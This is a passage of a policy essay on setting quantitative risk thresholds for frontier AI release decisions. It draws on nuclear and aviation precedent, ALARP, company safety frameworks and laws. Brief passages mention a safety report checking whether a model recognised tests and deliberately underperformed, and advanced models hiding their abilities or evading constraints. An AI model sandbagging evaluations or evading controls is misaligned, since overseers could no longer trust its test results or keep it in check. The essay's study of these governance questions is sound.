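The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error. It blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of allowing for common causes, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. An estimate that treats the steps of a cyberattack as independent has the same problem. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its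 endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

But the Commission kept the method. Lewis's group had called fault trees and event trees the best tool available, provided there was enough data, and recommended using them more widely to decide which safety problems deserved attention. Two months after the Commission's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied less than a 5% chance of any core melting in that time. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, but it gave reason to doubt it. The study was more useful about causes. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident began with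 a stuck valve and a leak that the operators misread.

Nuclear engineers could later improve many of the study's inputs, because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted. A few inputs to AI risk models can also be measured, such as how often employees click on phishing emails or how far novices get in a laboratory. But there is no comparable way to count how many people would try to start an epidemic if AI made it easier.

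## How a threshold enters a deployment decision

A company has to decide whether to release a finished model even if nobody can say how many people would use it to try to start an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways for a risk threshold to affect that decision. The company can compare the threshold directly with an estimate of the model's risk. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which test scores would imply too much risk and then comparing the model's scores with those.

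### Estimate, compare, add safeguards, repeat

Other industries usually take the direct route. Suppose a company estimates that its new model would add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and the cap is 0.5. It starts checking the identity of customers who want help with security research, and the estimate falls to 0.6. It then monitors accounts more closely, the estimate falls to 0.4, and the company releases the model. If it had had no more safeguards to add when the estimate was 0.6, it could have offered the model to fewer customers or held it back.

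A company that keeps repeating the estimate may eventually pass by luck. Suppose a model really adds 0.7 points, and errors give each fresh estimate a 20% chance of coming out below 0.5. If the company adds five useless safeguards and makes a fresh estimate after each, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The company would do better to keep the original estimate and change only the inputs that a safeguard affects, such as the number of criminals with access, and only when it has evidence that the safeguard works.

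A cap on the risk from releasing a model also doesn't cover its use inside the company. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. A regulator worried about theft or loss of control would need to require the same comparison before internal use, and perhaps before a large training run.

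### Median, mean or upper bound

The rule also needs to specify which figure from the risk estimate must stay below the cap, because an estimate that reflects uncertainty is a range and the cap is a single number.

Suppose specialists think a model most likely adds a little risk but might add a lot. Their median estimate is 0.2 points, so they consider the true figure equally likely to be above or below that. Their 95th percentile is 2 points, which leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is higher still. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve whose logarithm has the familiar bell shape, these two numbers also determine the mean:

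mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(2/0.2)/1.645 ≈ 1.40.

That gives a mean of about 0.53 points. Under a cap of 0.5 points, the model passes on the median but fails on the mean and the 95th percentile. A company that can choose which of the three to use after seeing the results will prefer the median.

If the specialists have judged their own uncertainty correctly, this model has a 26% chance of exceeding the cap. Out of 100 models with the same estimate, about 26 would exceed it and 74 would not. A rule based on the median would release all 100, while a rule based on either of the other figures would block them all. The table shows the highest risk estimate that could pass under each version of the rule if every estimate were as spread out as this one.

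| Figure that must not exceed 0.5 | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true figure exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | 1.33 | 5 | 50% |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 24% |
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5% |

The mean has the strongest theoretical justification. If a model is equally likely to add nothing or 1 point to the chance of an attack, then as far as anyone can tell, releasing it raises that chance by 0.5 points. The median does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. If the specialists raised their 95th percentile from 2 points to 6 and left the median at 0.2, the mean would rise to 1.7, but the model would still pass if judged by the median.

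However, the mean depends heavily on the part of the estimate with the least evidence. In the original example, the worst 5% of possibilities account for 40% of the mean, so two teams that disagree only about that 5% could reach opposite verdicts.

An upper bound such as the 95th percentile guards against underestimating the risk but blocks many safe models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that developers need more confidence in a safety claim as the system becomes more safety-critical, but notes that there is no standard for how much confidence frontier developers need. A regulator could set one by using the mean for fraud, where a mistake is recoverable, and the 95th percentile for epidemics.

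Even an upper bound doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it could be. Banks have the same difficulty with value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. Touzet and colleagues explain that conditional value-at-risk averages the losses on the other 5% of days, which gives a better picture of extreme losses. The same calculation for the model above gives an average of 4.3 points across the worst 5% of possibilities, more than double the 95th percentile.

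### Two limits with ALARP between them

Under a single cap of 0.5 points, a company whose model adds 0.49 has no reason to install even a cheap safeguard. Many regulators therefore set an upper and a lower limit, as Britain does for nuclear plants, and require operators to make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained this arrangement to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which calls risks in the middle band "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People live with a tolerable risk because of the benefits that come with it, but they keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

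The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about an unsecured mine roadway, the Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made "reasonably practicable" central to the British system. Koessler and colleagues note that the nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries have since adopted ALARP in various countries.

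HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, stresses that this is different from balancing costs and benefits. The company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

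Suppose the upper limit for an AI model is 0.5 points, the lower limit is 0.05, and the model adds 0.3. Stricter identity checks would reduce this to 0.2. If a billion-dollar attack does $10 billion of damage on average, the checks prevent $10 million of expected damage a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend them only if they cost $10 million or less. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to introduce them if they cost $15 million, but would not have to if they cost $1 billion.

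The company's obligation is much less clear if the checks cost $60 million. HSE's guide says there is "no simple formula", and that the permitted disproportion grows with the size of the risk. HSE also acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, tried to resolve the apparent conflict between the principle and conventional cost-benefit analysis.

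Critics complain that this vagueness makes companies too cautious. Nuclear Engineering International reports criticism that British nuclear regulation sometimes uses ALARP as a "ratchet", demanding ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. HSE's guide calls it a fallacy that ALARP requires standards to rise continually, since a company need not adopt a new control whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change its framework's principles.

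For frontier AI, vagueness could just as easily make companies too lax. British inspectors settle most cases by checking whether an employer follows good practice, which HSE has worked out with employers, unions and other groups. Frontier AI has much less settled practice, so a company would often have to argue from first principles, using its own figures for what a safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. ALARP also would not automatically force other companies to copy the most careful one, since HSE does not treat a high standard as binding just because a few employers have adopted it.

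*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, including neural networks, that engineers want to use in safety-critical work. It warns that too much pessimism about these models blocks useful technology, while too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely. An engineer can compare such a model with the established method it would replace, but this is much harder for a general-purpose system, which might replace thousands of methods.

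*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP also eases the problem of outcomes, such as human extinction, whose expected harm appears infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, and ALARP would require every available precaution, including never building the system. ALARP gives a usable answer only if someone assigns a finite value to the harm of extinction, or sets an upper limit on its probability and applies ALARP below that limit.

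### Consequences short of a ban

Crossing a limit does not have to stop a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might instead have to notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run further in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* likewise recommends using thresholds to identify when a model deserves closer scrutiny, as well as when its risk is intolerable.

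These milder consequences suit uncertain estimates because a regulator can attach a different one to each figure. It might require the company to inform its board if the 95th percentile exceeds 0.5 points, pay for outside tests if it exceeds 1, and get the regulator's permission if the mean exceeds 0.5. The model with a median of 0.2 would trigger all three.

The outside tests could change the result without any new safeguards. If they left the median at 0.2 but reduced the 95th percentile from 2 points to 0.6, the mean would fall from 0.53 to 0.25. The company would no longer need permission, though it would still have to inform the board. This rewards companies for gathering better evidence, but it also tempts them to claim more certainty than they have. The regulator would have to check why the range had narrowed.

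Notifying people of a high risk estimate achieves little if they can't act on it. If a board learns of the estimate on the morning of the launch and has no power to delay it, the main effect is that the board shares the blame.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

With the indirect route, the company does most of this work before it has a model to release. It builds a risk model, estimates the added risk at several levels of capability, and finds the level where the estimate reaches the cap. It then sets its capability threshold somewhat below that level to leave a safety margin. Koessler and colleagues compare this with American nuclear regulation, where officials use safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

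Suppose a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100. Specialists estimate the added risk at three scores, first for a model without safeguards and then for one whose safeguards remove two thirds of the risk.

| Test score | Added risk without safeguards (points) | Added risk with safeguards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The risk triples with every 20 points of score. Without safeguards, it reaches the cap of 0.5 at a score of about 69. With a safety margin of 10, the company sets its capability threshold at 59. If the trend continues above 80, the risk with safeguards reaches the cap at about 89, so the same margin puts the next threshold at 79. The company can therefore release a model that scores below 59 without these safeguards, and a model that scores between 59 and 79 with them. Above 79, it needs to strengthen the safeguards or withhold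 the model.

This gives the company a reason for each threshold and its safeguards. Current policies often lack such reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 10% on this point because its policy did not explain why the risk would stay tolerable once a model had crossed a capability threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

The company also has to allow for attacks that the risk model leaves out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends working out how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider danger they represent, then translating the overall limit into a limit for those scenarios. If the modelled attacks make up only half of the added risk from cybercrime, they can account for only 0.25 of the 0.5 points. This lowers the example threshold by another 13 points, to 46.

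An error in the risk model also shifts the capability threshold. If the specialists' estimates are three times too low, the true risk without safeguards reaches the cap at a score of 49, and a model scoring just under the threshold of 59 adds about 0.85 points. The safety margin of 10 is enough only if the true risk is at most about 1.7 times the estimate. If the estimates are instead three times too high, models would be safe up to a score of 89, and the company would be restricting many of them unnecessarily.

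The choice between median, mean and upper bound also matters here. If the figures in the table are medians, and each 95th percentile is ten times its median, as in the earlier estimate, the mean reaches the cap at a score of 51 and the 95th percentile reaches it at about 27. A company that wanted 95% confidence would therefore need a margin of 42 points instead of 10, and many harmless models would score above 27.

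The size of the margin also depends on how steeply risk rises with ability. If risk tripled every 5 points instead of every 20, a threefold error in estimated risk would move the threshold by only 5 points. But the test would then have to be very accurate, because underestimating a model's score by 5 points would understate its risk threefold. A good margin covers errors in both the risk estimate and the test score, along with any improvement in the model between tests and the chance that users defeat the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often include no safety margin, although European guidance calls for one.

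So the indirect route is still subject to the uncertainty in the risk estimates. Its main advantage is that the company can make those estimates months before a launch, when no particular product depends on them and outsiders have time to criticise them. When the model is ready, the company only has to run the test. But a threshold that nobody revises will go out of date as criminals and defences change, and one calculated for a monitored service would be wrong for a model with open weights. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both routes, so that a direct estimate can reveal when the capability threshold is wrong or outdated.

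### Can a limit bind if a company can override it?

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform", but not "determine", decisions on either route. A company would consider the risk estimate alongside factors such as capability thresholds, expert judgement, its own legal liability and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. There is a precedent in the more mature nuclear industry, where Britain's regulator, ONR, describes its own decisions as "risk-informed".

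The advice is based on how poor the estimates are. A strict rule would treat estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 points as completely different, even though the true figure might be anywhere from 0.05 to 5. It would also put more pressure on the people producing the estimate, since a small adjustment could decide whether a model launches.

Letting a company set aside an estimate it considers unreliable weakens one of the best reasons for having a threshold, which is to stop the company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. Suppose the cap is 0.5 points. A company that finds its model adds 0.9 can say that the estimate is unreliable, which will nearly always be true, but it is unlikely to look as hard for faults in an estimate of 0.3. Now suppose 100 models each really add 0.7 points, and errors put 40 of the estimates below the cap and 60 above it. If companies release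 those 40 and also dismiss half of the other estimates, for reasons that may each look reasonable, they release 70 models that should have failed.

A model's benefits are an even weaker reason for an override. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability has substantial benefits. But if the cap of 0.5 already reflects how useful the models are, a company that exceeds it because its model is useful has counted the benefits twice. To justify the override, the company would need to show that its model is more beneficial than the people who set the cap expected.

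A limit that a company can override can still discourage rationalisation if overriding it is difficult. The company could list the permitted reasons in advance, examine low risk estimates as critically as high ones, leave the decision to people who don't gain from the launch, and explain every override publicly. If the managers responsible for the launch can override the limit privately, for any reason, it barely constrains them.

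Another option is to block release when the estimate is above the cap, but not to guarantee approval when it is below. This suits risk models that in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. The rule would still block some safe models, so the company would need a way to present new evidence.

### Firm guarantees against the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues would not rely on probabilities for the most severe harms. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with "deterministic" requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Nuclear plant designers must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a sudden break in the main cooling system, even if the most important piece of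 safety equipment also failed.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, requires engineers to show with observations, measurements or tests that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. The Navy does not accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues want a similar division for AI. Developers would estimate probabilities for most dangers, but would have to prove safety against harms so severe that their probability "must be zero". This would avoid arguing over whether a 0.01% or a 0.001% chance of extinction is tolerable, or relying on estimates that could fail when they matter most. Touzet and colleagues expect models to need firm guarantees at about the stage when they become hard to evaluate, because they either score full marks on the available tests or hide their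 abilities.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet provide such proofs. A general-purpose AI system has too many possible uses to list and may find ways around the rules meant to constrain it, and developers can't safely test what happens if they lose control of it. The researchers therefore call for urgent research into systems whose safety can be verified.

Until that research succeeds, a regulator that demanded proof would in effect ban any system that could plausibly cause the worst harms. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban. A regulator could still demand narrower guarantees, for example that the computers used for a dangerous experiment have no connection to the internet. Inspectors can check that, although it doesn't prove the model is safe.

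Deterministic requirements don't bring the probability of disaster to zero in other industries either. They protect against the failures that engineers anticipated. Touzet and colleagues note that traditional deterministic analysis had struggled to predict the combination of equipment failures and human errors that caused the accident at Three Mile Island. HSE told the public that there is "no such thing as 'nil risk'". A firm requirement is valuable because a company can't trade it away for money or convenience, but someone still has to estimate the remaining risk.

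### Several dangers, one decision

A company has to make one decision about a model that may be dangerous in several ways. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly judge each danger separately in their policies and give little guidance on how to combine them. It is unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model. The invented figures below show how much the answer matters.

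| Danger | Added yearly risk (points) | Cap (points) | Share of cap used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Week-long national power cut | 0.02 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Epidemic that kills a million people | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 120% |

If the model must satisfy every cap, the risk of an epidemic blocks deployment. If the company averages the shares, the result is 53% and the model passes. Averaging lets good results on cybercrime offset an excessive risk of an epidemic, which defeats the purpose of having a separate cap. The company could give epidemics more weight, but it would then have to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. Weights are even harder to choose for discrimination or loss of privacy.

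Requiring a model to satisfy every cap makes false alarms more likely as the number of caps grows. Suppose a safe model faces ten caps, and errors give it a 10% chance of failing each. If the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one. A regulator that also used the 95th percentile for every danger would block still more safe models. It could instead use the 95th percentile only for the most serious dangers and the mean for the rest.

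Separate caps don't control the total risk, so a regulator could add an overall limit on expected deaths or financial losses, as long as models still had to meet every separate cap.

In some industries, a regulator may accept an increase in one risk if the company has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". An AI company might fund better screening of orders for genetic material to offset its model's contribution to the risk of an epidemic. That is fairly easy to defend because the screening reduces the same danger. Offsetting the risk of an epidemic by preventing bank fraud would be harder to justify, because the benefit would go to different people from those who might die.

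Separate risk estimates can also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that an ability may cause little concern alone and much more alongside another. For example, a model that is moderately good at both biology and hacking might help someone design a pathogen and also get past a supplier's security checks. If a biology team assumes the checks will work and a cybersecurity team counts only financial losses, each could report an acceptable risk, and the sum of their figures would still omit that attack.

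## Who sets the thresholds and who checks them

AI companies choose most of the limits on frontier AI themselves, and they usually produce the evidence that a model stays within them. As of December 2026, these limits mainly concern what a model can do. Laws in California and New York define how large a harm must be before a developer has to address it, but neither sets a maximum probability for that harm.

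### What companies limit

The table sorts the limits in five companies' safety frameworks by what someone would have to measure. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed its July policy as current. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on a comparison of 2025 frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

| Company | Date of framework | What the thresholds measure | Closest thing to a limit on risk |
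|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Ability | A strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Ability | Remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Ability | No deployment until the company has addressed the risk |
| Meta | July 2025 | Ability to bring about specific catastrophes | No release of a model that gives "significant uplift" towards one |
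| xAI | August 2025 | Rate of bad behaviour in tests | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

None of these limits is a maximum probability of harm, though xAI's look most like one because they are numbers. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. But the Future of Life Institute points out that xAI did not connect these figures to any scenario of harm or particular safeguards.

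Estimating risk from how often a model answers dangerous questions would take several more facts. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each time someone rephrases a dangerous question, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the model instead always answers the same 5% of questions, rephrasing doesn't help, but everyone who asks those questions gets an answer, so the danger depends on which questions they are. A model could meet xAI's limit in either case. The risk would also depend on how many people wanted to build a weapon.

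Meta ties each of its risk levels to a decision. It can release a "moderate" model, must not release a "high" one, and must stop developing a "critical" one. The levels depend on how much the model would help someone carry out a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance, so their definitions include the harm but not its probability.

According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), Google introduced "tracked" levels in September 2026 below its red lines for weapons and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one of the company's newest models against both the tracked levels and the red lines for weapons, and considers whether the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The tracked levels give Google an earlier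 warning, but they still describe a model's abilities.

Anthropic comes closer to limiting probability, but in words rather than numbers. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". It reports its own risks in similar language. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

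One reader might take those phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and the precautions fail. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%. Both readings are reasonable, and the second gives a risk 15 times as high.

Anthropic uses numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The numbers make the threshold more definite, but they measure ability and its effects on research, not the likelihood of a disaster.

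OpenAI has everything it would need for a risk threshold except a stated level of acceptable risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels".

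The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe under OpenAI's newer framework but fall below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic similarly uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for threats to human existence or the stability of the world, and deals with California's much lower threshold in separate documents.

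### Rules written after the model

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how hard it is for a company to finish its rules in advance. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached it. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity.

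OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards were good enough when it already had a model it wanted to release. This was partly excusable, because it is hard to design safeguards for an ability nobody has seen. But OpenAI could have set a limit on risk in 2023 and used it to judge whatever safeguards it later developed, even though the limit would not have determined which ones to build.

Companies' limits can also depend on their rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow themselves to consider competitors' models, and Meta's "critical" level applies only to a model that "uniquely" makes a catastrophe possible. Most of these clauses relax the requirements, but some of Anthropic's commitments tighten them. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic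 risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions.

The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

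### What the law leaves open

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a risk threshold. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk is acceptable. They must also justify their approach and add safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail.

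But a company can measure what a model can do instead of estimating the probability of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, mostly sorts models into three tiers by capability. As a safety margin, if OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It also assumes that users may eventually get a model to do more than its testers did. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because it considers its methods too immature.

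The Code requires a company to explain why it finds a risk acceptable, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept. Two signatories could therefore give careful explanations for accepting very different levels of risk.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It specifies the size of the harm but not the highest probability allowed, which are h and p in the exceedance cap P(H ≥ h) ≤ p.

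Suppose three developers estimate the yearly chance that their models will contribute to such an incident, and each decides its own figure is acceptable.

| Developer | Chance per year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| B | 0.1% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 64% |

All three could describe their limits honestly and keep to them. The figure of 50 people doesn't distinguish between them, although C is 5,000 times as dangerous as A in any one year. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. That wording presumably excludes a one-in-a-billion chance and includes C's 5%, but it is much less clear whether B's 0.1% is material.

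A single severity figure, like the cap on billion-dollar attacks, doesn't distinguish between harms above it and excludes smaller ones, however many there are. It is still useful because it gives developers a common definition of which events to model. A legislature could turn it into a risk threshold by adding a probability, or into a curve by adding several pairs of severities and probabilities.

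New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures and also sets no maximum probability. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Those frameworks set no maximum probability either, which makes the omission from the laws less surprising.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. An official who has to approve or refuse a model must decide how much danger is too much, even if the law sets no numerical threshold.

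The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, has so far led to more checking but no common limit on risk. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they need a defined limit to check whether its risk is too high.

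Anthropic's chief executive proposes going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how carefully people build it. This is a good reason not to treat any forecast as inevitable, but it is also a reason to set a limit, since a limit is most useful when developers can act to stay below it. Amodei's goal is to make the risks "very small", which, like "acceptable levels", leaves open how much risk is too much.

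### What experts told the OECD

In the survey that Schuett and colleagues ran with the OECD in autumn 2024, experts objected strongly to companies setting thresholds alone. The organisers invited 379 people, including 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Of the 116 who finished, about a quarter worked in universities, a quarter in the public sector, a fifth in the private sector and a fifth in civil society. About 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in most of the world.

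The scores below use the survey's scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

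The respondents preferred panels that include several kinds of stakeholder, but they were less sure that thresholds should be numerical. Asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. They also disliked the idea of a single threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), which fits how other industries set different limits for different harms.

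Of nine possible ways to justify a risk threshold, the experts were least enthusiastic about using people's preferences. Cost-benefit analysis was among the most popular. This conflicts somewhat with their support for broad panels, because a panel that includes members of the public but gives little weight to what the public will tolerate would mostly just endorse the experts' calculations.

People from the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents tended to agree (0.70). They were also less keen on requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). Only about 25 people in the private sector finished the survey, and not all of them worked for AI developers, so these gaps are suggestive at most.

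A public consultation that ran alongside the survey drew 45 participants. Thirteen of them discussed risk thresholds, and some doubted that such thresholds were practical. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

### Who should choose the level

Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set risk thresholds, as they do in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration sets one standard for how often planes may crash, rather than leaving it to each manufacturer, and people who dislike the standard can complain to the politicians who oversee the agency. When an AI company sets its own limit, people who dislike it can stop buying the company's products, but this will not protect them if criminals use those products against them.

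At the companies, very few people decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and deploy a model. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These people may be conscientious, but nobody outside the companies chose them to decide how much danger the public should face.

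Competition is another reason for a common limit. Suppose two companies could each release a model that adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. One adopts a cap of 0.5 percentage points and holds its model back. The other releases its model and wins the customers. The careful company loses money, and the public still faces most of the danger. A regulator could hold both companies to the cap.

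However, a limit isn't automatically legitimate because a regulator set it. An agency that copied its number from an industry proposal after a few private meetings would have little more authority than the industry. A regulator would need to publish its reasons and give the people exposed to the risk a real chance to object. Even then, an American regulator would be choosing a limit for a model that criminals could use against a hospital in Kenya, where most people can't vote in American elections. An international agreement could give Kenya's government a say, but it would probably take years.

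This delay is the main argument for companies to start now. They know their models best, and they can change their rules quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a pace few regulators could match. Companies can also act before any law requires it, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026. Eadicicco attributes the announcement of the pause to an essay by the chief executive. However, a company can also end a voluntary pause on its own.

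If companies published probability limits now, regulators would have specific numbers to criticise, but they might simply adopt them instead. Regulators in other industries often copied existing limits, and company frameworks have already shaped AI law. A lenient limit that a company chose for its own convenience in 2026 could still be in force ten years later. A company could make this less likely by explaining how it chose its limit and giving it an expiry date, which would give regulators a reason to review it.

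Choosing the cap on added risk is a value judgement, so it would be sensible to leave it to the regulator. The companies would do much of the technical work, with each proposing how to show that its model stays below the cap. But the regulator would also have to specify the baseline for measuring added risk, and whether the mean or an upper bound of the estimate must stay below the cap. Otherwise companies could loosen a strict limit by making these choices themselves.

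Developers say they want more public involvement. Anthropic would like third parties, such as national regulators, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Neither company's position commits it to a particular level of acceptable risk.

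### The incentive to estimate low

A regulator could set a good cap and still fail to control the risk if companies' estimates were too low. A company loses sales when a high estimate delays its model, but if a low estimate is wrong, much of the harm falls on other people, and years may pass before anyone notices.

The bias can arise without anyone lying. Suppose an honest estimate of a model's added risk is 0.9 points, calculated by multiplying five factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. If the analysts set each factor 15% lower, the estimate falls to 0.4 points (0.9 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.4), and the model passes a cap of 0.5. Each factor is probably uncertain by much more than 15%, so a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might not object to any of them.

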